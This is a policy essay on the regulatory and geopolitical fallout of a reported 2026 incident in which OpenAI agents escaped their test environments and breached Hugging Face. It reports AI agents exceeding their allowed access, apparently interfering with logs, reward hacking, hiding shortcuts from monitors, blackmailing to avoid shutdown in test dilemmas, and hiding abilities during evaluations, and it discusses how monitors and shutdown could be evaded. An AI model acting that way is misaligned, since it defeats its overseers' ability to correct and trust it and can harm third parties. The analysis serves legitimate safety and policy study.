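Many people thought the breach meant very little. Platformer's column lists three dismissive arguments from social media. The first was that the breach was a marketing stunt, since a frightening story makes OpenAI's models look powerful. The second was that software has no intentions, so there is nothing new to worry about. The third was that the agents were only imitating stories about hackers in their training data.

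The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, finds none of these arguments convincing. OpenAI may have enjoyed looking powerful, but it had lost control of its models for days and faced a police matter, which made the incident poor publicity. The other two arguments could be correct without making anyone safer, because an agent that deletes a hospital's records does the same harm whether or not it has intentions or got the idea from a novel.

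Nguyen and colleagues make a better objection. They accept that the breach was serious but think words like "rogue" and "misaligned" distract from the people who ran the test. An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May and did not shut anything down. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff advised that the evaluation could continue. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, three days before the intrusion began. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to begin with these decisions, because a company can start to build a legal defence by blaming an uncontrollable machine.

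OpenAI's own account supports much of this, since the company admits that early signals should have triggered an earlier response. But Nguyen and colleagues go further and write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI found that the safeguards in its public version of ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. As a very rough illustration, though, a hundredfold fall from 700 agents would still leave seven, and a larger test would leave more. The models can be misaligned even if managers were also negligent. Platformer makes the same point, that labs are responsible for models they do not fully control.

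Some people concluded from the breach that governments should control AI more tightly, while others, including companies, concluded that the existing controls had left Hugging Face short of defences. Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself with the best American models because the Trump administration had made their developers restrict hacking abilities before release. It turned instead to Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. Within a week Nvidia had gathered more than 40 organisations into an alliance promoting open AI tools for defence, an effort Platformer regards mostly as lobbying.

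### What was binding, and did anyone slow down?

By early December 2026, four and a half months after the disclosure, none of the new American measures had given a frontier lab a new legal duty. The published text of the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still the version that Lieu and Moran introduced in July. The accord was voluntary, and the limits that Altman and Brockman suggested were only a proposal. The only legal force came from older laws, through subpoenas and the California lawsuit.

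The federal government can already issue binding orders against a leading AI lab. Lieu's office mentions that the Commerce Department had recently used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. That order was not a response to the Hugging Face breach. In the first weeks after a disaster, existing powers like this one may matter more than any bill.

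OpenAI slowed down for a while, which set back its research, but there is little sign that the industry as a whole slowed. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident safety decisions, but it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026), Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on a test of real freelance projects, about twice the score of OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. Developers might have moved even faster without the breach.

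Five steps lead from a disaster to lasting restraint. The first was easily completed after the breach, as national politicians noticed it. The next two were partly completed, as several politicians took the breach as evidence about AI in general and some wanted restraint. The fourth step, turning that demand into binding rules, had not been completed, but it's too early to call that a failure. The American drug law took 11 months after thalidomide, and an equally quick response to this breach would come in June 2027.

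How much should this lower anyone's hopes for the response to a real disaster? Probably not by much, because a weak response to a small event is what we would expect in either case. Take the 25 percent chance of effective restraint from the worked example. Suppose that a world which would respond well to a mid-sized disaster had an 80 percent chance of passing nothing binding within a few months of a breach this small, and that any other world had a 95 percent chance. Then

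$$P(\text{restraint} \mid \text{nothing binding}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.80}{0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.95} \approx 22\%$$

These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. A three-point fall is small, but it would remove more than half of the margin above the 20 percent break-even point.

The breach may also have changed how a later disaster would affect policy. Congress now has bills with sponsors from both parties, more than a thousand AI workers have asked for the tools to slow AI development, and the leading companies have endorsed outside audits. If an AI system killed several hundred people in 2027, legislators could start from existing bills, though they might well choose one written with a much smaller accident in mind.

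## Could the response fix the visible failure and miss the larger danger?

A bill written for a small accident may address that accident well and still miss the larger danger. So misdirected regulation, the most likely response in the worked example, doesn't require anyone to be foolish or corrupt.

### How sensible decisions lead to the wrong rules

Suppose criminals use AI agents to black out a region for ten days, and 600 people die. Investigators look for the immediate causes and find that a power company was running old software on its control systems and that an AI company failed to notice a stolen account. Parliament orders power companies to update their software and AI companies to check their customers' identities. The attacks stop, journalists turn to other stories, and ministers can fairly say that the law worked. By then the frontier labs have trained two more generations of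 models with the same methods, and nobody has had to show that those models would let people correct them.

Everyone in this story had a good reason to stop where they did. Investigators can prove that a computer was out of date much more easily than they can prove a flaw in how companies train AI. Legislators like rules that they can show are working. Even the best of Birkland's five patterns, in which a careful investigation leads to changes based on its findings, could produce misdirected regulation if the investigators were asked only about the blackout.

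Some of the reaction to the Hugging Face breach has focused on the visible failure rather than the larger danger. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI* describes two letters, with 51 signatures between them, asking how the companies' agents escaped their test environments and who was watching. Answering these fair questions leads mainly to better-sealed tests. OpenAI's finding that its training had rewarded cheating comes closer to explaining why the agents escaped. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, urged the government to examine systemic failures as well.

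The Stop Rogue AI Act is a clearer example. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would give the government's standards agency up to a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would call for a continuous inventory of an organisation's agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents did. They would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Better records might have helped Hugging Face trace its intruders to OpenAI sooner, but they would not have changed how OpenAI trained the models.

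It is less certain that attention will move on for good. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) followed 13 days later. But interest returned within three months, without a mid-sized disaster. In early December, members of Congress put forward two bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described as the most comprehensive so far.

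### When better AI is offered as the cure

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a disaster is likely to draw attention to the wrong danger. An AI far more intelligent than humans, they say, would not make a clumsy takeover attempt that left people time to stop it. If humanity survives a disaster, a much weaker system probably caused it, and people will learn lessons about weaker systems.

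Their example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies could use the disaster to argue for building more capable AI. They could say that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, so they must be allowed to hurry ahead with AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had to "jailbreak" the model, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, the companies could say that the model was too stupid to recognise the trick, and that the solution is a smarter model with a better understanding of its situation.

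These arguments would be hard to resist because they are partly true. A smarter model would probably recognise more tricks, and defenders do need good tools. When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude models to carry out most of an attack, it argued that such models should still be developed because the same abilities make them crucial for defence. But a model that understands its situation better can more easily tell when people are testing it, and could use that knowledge to behave well only during tests. An improvement that prevents a repeat of the disaster might therefore make a loss of control harder to foresee.

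Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is weakest where it infers that people will learn the wrong lesson because a weaker system caused the disaster. An agent of moderate ability could act against its developer, kill several hundred people and still be caught. That would be a small version of the larger danger, and some people would recognise it as one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, yet a bill that cites the breach covers systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such recognition to be rare, because they think each escape attempt will be only slightly more competent than the last and so will seem like nothing new until one succeeds.

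They also doubt that AI companies could learn the right lesson if they tried. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes because they understood every component. These causes included a worn wire near a leaking coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer mostly retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what inside the model produced it. That description is a little too harsh on OpenAI, which traced some of the July cheating to a particular training run. Even so, identifying the training that caused a fault doesn't show whether more training has removed it.

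Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a misdirected response could also help. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a disaster caused by a fairly simple AI to justify the ban, much as American officials used the September 11 attacks to justify invading Iraq. The ban would address the larger danger even though it had little to do with the disaster. This would require people in several governments to have decided they wanted a ban before the disaster happened.

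### Money for resilience

Governments might also spend their money on resilience, the ability to withstand harm, and underfund prevention. After an AI-assisted epidemic, a finance minister could pay for vaccines, air filters and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These would save lives wherever the next pathogen came from. AI companies would have no reason to oppose them, but a limit on frontier AI would immediately face rich opponents. AI would probably help design the vaccines too, so many people might remember it as part of the rescue.

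Governments may not even do this much, judging by their response to COVID-19. Where they do spend the money, it could reduce existential risk somewhat. Suppose that the 10 percent baseline consists of 7 percentage points from loss of control and 3 from misuse, such as engineered pandemics. If resilience halves the part from misuse, the total falls to 8.5 percent. Now suppose that the same programme pays for a rush to build defensive AI, which makes loss of control a fifth more likely:

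$$7 \times 1.2 + 3 \times 0.5 = 9.9$$

Almost all of the benefit is gone. If the rush made loss of control a quarter more likely, the total would be 10.25 percent, and the programme would have done harm. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why people worried mainly about engineered pandemics and those worried mainly about loss of control can disagree about whether the same spending is misdirected.

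### The same mistake in training

AI developers already face a small version of this problem, because training can remove the behavior they saw in a model and leave its cause unchanged.

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, while open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, which could be mistaken for success.

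The model may also have taken more shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a finding from Google's safety report that features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions. If that reflects a real increase, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and was not part of any model Google released. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

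*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Anthropic's efforts to stop models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, including some where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1 percent.

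Yet training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. They saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such cases. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

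Training worked better when the researchers gave the model examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI offered thoughtful advice. These examples looked much less like the test, but they improved the model's test result just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and they also improved its result on the separate audit. The American drug law of 1962 had a similar advantage because it covered every drug.

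A law that requires AI models to pass a fixed set of tests could cause this problem. Companies would have a strong reason to train on cases like those in the tests, and a model could pass every test without being safer in other situations. A year after Anthropic's first report on blackmail, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

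### What each measure could reach

One way to judge the measures proposed since July 2026 is to ask what each would do if an AI system far more capable than today's resisted people's attempts to control it.

| Measure | What it affects | Value against such a system |
|---|---|---|
| Test security | The computers and monitors around a model during tests | Some, until the system can outwit them |
| Incident reporting | What officials know about earlier failures | Indirect, if weaker systems showed the same fault |
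| Liability | What a failure costs the company | Little, except as an incentive beforehand |
| Shutdown capability | Models on computers the developer controls | High before the system escapes, very little afterwards |
| Limits on capability | Whether anyone builds the system | Highest, if the limit measures the right thing and rivals obey it |

Test security includes OpenAI's new monitoring and the promise in the White House accord to keep models from hacking by accident. Better security would probably have prevented the July breach, but it becomes less useful as models improve. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions, often in ways that nobody thought to forbid. Monitors that read a model's reasoning would also miss anything the model had learned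 not to write down.

Incident reports are useful mainly as warnings about later models. The 15-day reporting deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act is reasonable for a breach that people have already contained, but it would be no use against a system that had escaped and was spreading, and nobody can report deception they haven't noticed.

Liability requires a court and someone to sue after the harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft from October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, which would encourage companies to prevent harms they can afford to pay for. A company that caused the end of civilisation would never pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit can't reflect the full risk. A "duty of care" could go further, because it applies before anything has gone wrong. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull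 Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The protection this offered against the larger danger would depend largely on whether "reasonable" steps included preparing for a model that resists control.

A power to shut systems down matters more, since it could end a loss of control in its first hours. It works only if the system has no copies elsewhere and somebody realises in time that a shutdown is needed. A system with the goal of staying in operation would have good reason to copy itself and to hide the need for a shutdown.

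Only limits on capability avoid the need to beat such a system, because they stop people from building it. Several measures that sound like limits only check finished models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the three main bills in Congress by early December would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released a model. But OpenAI never planned to release the model responsible for most of the July breach. In a September letter to senators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for independent examination before companies use models internally too. Even that would come after training, which could be too late for a system able to escape while still in the lab.

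The threshold for using a power also matters. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes a proposal that would apply when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage are at stake. If a model hid its abilities during a test but had not yet harmed anyone, officials would have to argue that it might cause that much harm. A plan from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would set hazard levels for AI, as American officials do for nuclear sites, and include loss of control among the hazards. It would also test the levels against real incidents, which is sensible but could tie them to the failures that have already happened.

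### Could partial rules lead to better ones?

The best reply to this concern is that governments rarely write good rules for a new danger from scratch. They build on inspectors, reporting channels and legal powers they created for something else. For example, Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market with a power Congress had created in 1938 in response to a different drug.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered two Anthropic models offline under an export law that was not written to control AI models. One of them, Mythos 5, later returned in a limited form with added safeguards, according to Axios. Security inspections could also serve a purpose they weren't designed for, because inspectors who entered a lab to check the security of its tests might be the first outsiders to notice a model hiding what it can do.

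Politicians' ambitions also seem to have grown since the summer. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws. Companies that signed the White House accord had promised to use outside auditors, and by December the White House's SI Force had set an end-of-month deadline for frontier developers to hire them. This is only modest evidence that weak measures lead to stronger ones, because the bills haven't passed and a deadline doesn't guarantee a good audit.

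There are two main reasons to doubt that partial rules will help. The first is that they can give false assurance. Once a government has certified a model, its owner can give it more access, customers can stop asking questions, and a safety researcher who objects has to explain why the regulator is wrong. If the certificate rests on tests that the company trained for, everyone may take more risk than they would without it. The second is that partial rules can use up political will. Legislators who have passed one difficult AI law may feel they have dealt with the problem, and the law's supporters may not get them to spend another year on a second. A weak national law can also remove stronger local ones, which is why the ARI letter asked Congress not to trade away state laws for a lower federal standard.

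Returning to the worked example, suppose that misdirected rules turn out in one of two ways. If they lead to better rules, they cut existential risk by a fifth. If they create false assurance or use up political will, they raise it by a fifth. The disaster remains a security factor as long as the average multiplier for misdirected rules stays below about 1.06. With a probability $p$ that they lead to better rules, the break-even point is

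$$0.8p + 1.2(1-p) = 1.0625, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.34$$

On these invented numbers, partial rules would need to lead to better ones a little more than a third of the time. That doesn't seem impossible, though nobody has measured how often it happens.

### What would settle the disagreement?

The most useful evidence would come from comparing models' results on legally required tests with their results on tests that companies haven't seen. If models steadily improved on the required tests but not on the unseen ones, as happened in Anthropic's experiments, the rules would be creating false assurance. If models improved on both, companies would probably be making them safer in general. A regulator could make this comparison cheaply by keeping some of its tests secret and changing them every few months.

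Later legislation in American states would also be informative, since some already have laws on frontier AI and others don't. If states with a first law were more likely than politically similar states without one to pass a stronger law, that would support the stepping-stone view. If their legislators instead stopped introducing AI safety bills, the first law may have used up their willingness to act. States with a first law probably cared more about AI to begin with, so the comparison would have to account for that.

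Knowing how inspectors use their powers would help. An agency that delayed a model because of a danger not on its original list would be doing what Kelsey did. One that checked logs for three years and never changed a company's plans would be a bad sign, unless outside evaluators had also found nothing wrong. But this evidence could take several years to collect, and the labs may build much more capable systems in that time.

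## Would a disaster make the United States and China race harder or cooperate?

An American law would not stop Chinese labs from continuing their work. The worked example gave effective restraint a multiplier of 0.5, which assumes that restraint reaches every lab that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that American labs account for 6 of the 10 percentage points of existential risk and Chinese labs for the other 4, and that only the United States acts after a disaster. Halving the American part brings the total to 7 percent, a multiplier of 0.7. With the rest of the example unchanged, the risk after a disaster would be 10.25 percent, so the disaster would be a risk factor. The split is invented, but under the example's other assumptions, a disaster that led only to American restraint would lower the risk only if American labs accounted for more than 80 percent of it.

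This calculation holds the pace of Chinese labs constant, but a disaster might lead China to slow down too, or lead both countries to speed up.

### Blaming the other side

Suppose AI agents shut down the power grid of a Chinese province for a week, and investigators in Beijing trace the traffic to servers in Virginia. The agents might belong to a criminal, a lab whose experiment went wrong, or the American military. OpenAI took four days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and Liu reported testimony that the agents had tried to interfere with logs. Two rival governments, with less reason to help each other than those companies had, might take far longer to agree on what had happened.

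Chinese officials might also doubt that a private company had acted alone. After Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

American officials already use harm from Chinese AI as a reason to stay ahead. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This argument would be much harder to oppose after a cyberattack that killed hundreds of people.

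If leaders then came to see AI as a matter of national survival, they could classify the investigation, exempt military projects from safety tests, and treat a researcher who published the cause as someone helping the enemy. The other government would notice the secrecy and assume the worst. A false accusation could start this as easily as a true one, and the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests that the truth might never emerge.

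### Wanting what the disaster displayed

A disaster could also speed up the race even if no one blamed a foreign government, because it would show what AI can do. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. If a similar attack had cut off a large city's water, military planners would have learned that AI could do this, and some would have wanted the same ability.

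After the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin sped up the Soviet atomic bomb program. A general would be less tempted to build an AI system like one that had turned against its owners, but he might conclude that its developers were careless and that his own engineers would do better.

### A race in which the danger cancels out

That belief is central to the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Its author, David Tan, imagines two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. In the simplest version, the country that deploys first pays a cost $I$ and takes the whole prize, worth $V$. The system is safe with probability $\pi$. If it isn't, it causes a catastrophe that costs each country $D$, including the one that held back. The expected payoffs for the leader, who deploys first, and the follower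 are

$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = -(1-\pi)D$$

A country does better by going first whenever $L$ is larger than $F$. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

$$\pi V > I$$

Tan argues that the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect whether a country races, because a country that waits would suffer just as much from its rival's mistake as it would from its own. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. He concludes that a warning shot won't slow the race if it only convinces both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

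The warning can even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first is then

$$L - F = \pi_{\text{self}}V - I + D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$$

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. A leader who expects the other country's AGI to cause a catastrophe has a reason, even a moral one, to build AGI first, and that reason gets stronger the larger the catastrophe they expect. The heads of several American labs have defended their work similarly, by arguing that less careful people would otherwise lead AI development.

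### When perceived risk rises from 5 to 30 percent

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the cost of deploying is 20 and a catastrophe would be a loss of 500. Before a disaster, both countries think that any AGI deployed now would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they trust both systems equally, they raise this estimate to 30 percent for both after the disaster. If each trusts only itself, it raises the estimate for its rival's system to 30 percent and leaves its own at 5 percent.

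| What a country believes | Payoff if it deploys first | Payoff if the rival does | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 5% risk for both | 50 | −25 | 75 |
| After, equal trust: 30% for both | −100 | −150 | 50 |
| After, trusting only itself: 5% for itself, 30% for the rival | 50 | −150 | 200 |

With equal trust, the disaster weakens the urge to deploy, because a more dangerous system is less likely to deliver the prize. The condition for deploying still depends on the probability of safety, even though the harm from the catastrophe cancels out. But each country would still rather lose 100 than 150, so it deploys a system that it expects to do more harm than good. Tan calls this the "suicide region". With these numbers, either country would prefer to let the other go first only if the perceived risk exceeded 80 percent. A single government of both countries would deploy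 at a risk of 5 percent but refuse at 30 percent.

When each country trusts only itself, the advantage of deploying first rises from 75 to 200. They can't both be right that their own system is safer. If both systems really carry a 30 percent risk, whichever country deploys first loses 100 on average, although it expected to gain 50.

A small difference in trust is enough to speed up the race. If a country estimates its rival's risk at 30 percent, it will be more eager to deploy than before the disaster as long as it estimates its own risk at below about 26 percent. It could therefore accept most of the warning and still race harder. This seems a real danger after a disaster abroad.

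### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if you wait. Tan models a race already under way, so he leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. Suppose we add that outcome and give it a value of zero. Before the disaster, a country that expected its rival to hold back would still deploy, for a gain of 50. After the disaster, with equal trust, it would hold back too, because deploying would be worth −100. So even if a disaster couldn't stop a race in progress, it might still lead two countries to call one off, provided each could see that the other had stopped.

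Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 study that Tan discusses, written for the research organisation RAND. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. But a country that trusted only itself would not hold back, because it would still expect to gain 50 by deploying.

The model also assumes that the winner takes everything. In the equal-trust case, if the countries agreed to share the prize equally, neither would gain by going first, and the race would end. At 30 percent risk, promising the loser about 47 percent of the prize would make each country as cautious as the single government. But if each country trusted only itself, going first would still have a large advantage, 117.5, even with an equal split. AI has not had a single winner so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier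 models in the same month, November 2026.

Finally, real governments can do more than deploy or wait. They can test for longer. In Tan's formula, safety improves with research time $\tau$ at a rate $\lambda$:

$$\pi = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

If a disaster showed that the research done so far had left a 30 percent risk rather than the 5 percent everyone had assumed, developers would need a total research time of about two and a half times what they had already put in to reach 5 percent. A government that believed its rival was close behind might not allow them that long.

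### Why winning could be a disaster too

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) question whether a well-informed country should want to win a race to superintelligence, which they define as AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and show that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

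An AI system that could cancel out another country's nuclear deterrent would have to be able to defeat the armed forces of a great power, so it could also defeat the country that built it if that country lost control. The system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up. But developers are thought most likely to lose control during fast growth, and competition would push them to go ahead before they were ready. Even a project that stayed under control could give the few people running it enormous power at home.

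Katzke and Futerman think a rival that understood all this might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, rather than wait to lose. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps small nuclear ones, in the hope of keeping the war limited. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: the rival doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself. A disaster that showed AI's military value would make the first much less likely. A project needing huge data centres would be hard to hide, and the third requires a close race that either side could lose.

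If these assumptions hold, the two countries face what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to. This matches the equal-trust case above once neither country has to deploy.

However, this argument against racing doesn't apply to leaders who hold a weaker belief about AI. Someone who expects AI to bring a richer economy and somewhat better weapons can favour moving fast without expecting a war over it. Katzke and Futerman say this wish for a general technological lead was the dominant view in American politics in 2024, although a congressional commission had just recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A frightening enough disaster could move people to the stronger belief, which implies that racing is self-defeating, but they might not draw that conclusion.

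### Reassurance or sabotage

An attack on data centres would be a preventive war, one that a country starts because it fears being much weaker later. Patell and Guest point out that this fear could cause a war even if AI could never give the country's rival such an advantage. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States demonstrate restraint, meaning that it convince its rivals it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise would help a little, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. The government could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave.

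Such promises are hard to believe. A penalty that seems heavy today might mean little to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it no longer needed to. Its leaders could also be replaced, or change their minds once they had that power. Patell and Guest concede that a rival convinced it was about to be completely dominated probably wouldn't be reassured. But a rival is likely to be unsure whether such domination is possible and whether the United States wants it, so a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack.

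A disaster would make reassurance more useful but harder to win support for at home. If AI agents had just killed people in Ohio, few senators would want to reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance would still serve America's own interest because a war with China would be extremely damaging. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

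In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and they propose relying on that threat to deter such bids. Rivals could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed.

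Critics doubt that the threat would be so reliable. AI improves in small steps, so it's hard to say which training run would justify an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Labs could spread their work over many sites or move it underground, and the country under attack might retaliate. Others question the premise. They argue that AI would have to meet very demanding technical conditions before it could limit a nuclear power's retaliation to a bearable level, and that without that prospect rivals would have much less reason for sabotage. In later work, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that countries can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility that countries could deliberately build trust.

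The threat of sabotage could make a disaster more likely and more dangerous. Someone who corrupts a training run can't be sure that the resulting model will fail harmlessly. And if countries expect sabotage, they may mistake an accident for an attack. If a Chinese lab's AI agents suddenly attacked the lab's own network, the lab would have to consider whether Americans had caused the attack.

### Would China pause?

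American politicians usually discuss this as a question about what China would do. At the September hearing, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, was more certain, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." She wanted to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards.

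Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned what he called "this whole China hypothesis". He asked why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media, and tightly controls its economy and society, would let rogue agents operate freely.

Gallego has a good point about China's motives. A government that censors its citizens' messages has strong reasons to fear software that ignores orders, and it would need no American pressure to act on that fear. But it could strictly control what the public can use while developing AI quickly in secret. Ernst's prediction is also weaker than it sounds, since it concerns a pause that the United States adopts alone. In Tan's model, the outcome depends on whether China would stop if it could see that the United States had stopped and expected the stop to last, and the three senators' remarks don't settle whether it would.

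Cooperation would require inspectors to be able to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have few links to the rest of the economy. Inspections have worked under those conditions in the past. Their expectation looks doubtful in 2026, because the leading labs use much the same kinds of chips and data centres to develop their most capable models and to serve paying customers. Tan adds that reliable monitoring would calm a race in its early stages but could intensify it at the end, because a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

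American export controls may also make inspection harder by pushing China to make its own chips, since inspectors can count chips more easily when most come from one foreign supplier. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it can buy from Nvidia under licence, as it tries to build its own.

### The talks of 2026

By the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). It also reported that they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Teams from the two countries had discussed AI alongside trade shortly before the visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

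*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". Neither passage mentions the Hugging Face breach, so it is unclear how much the breach contributed. *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that China's government later called the dialogue an "important pathway".

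The leaders were further apart on actual limits. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they took much the same positions when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi's appeals are some evidence that China would accept limits, but a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the one ahead to slow down, as the Soviet Union had in 1946.

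After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred first to "any military decisions" but then to "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The agreement might stop a machine from starting a war by itself, but it would do little to prevent a mistaken strike on a column of refugees, because approval from a tired officer would satisfy it.

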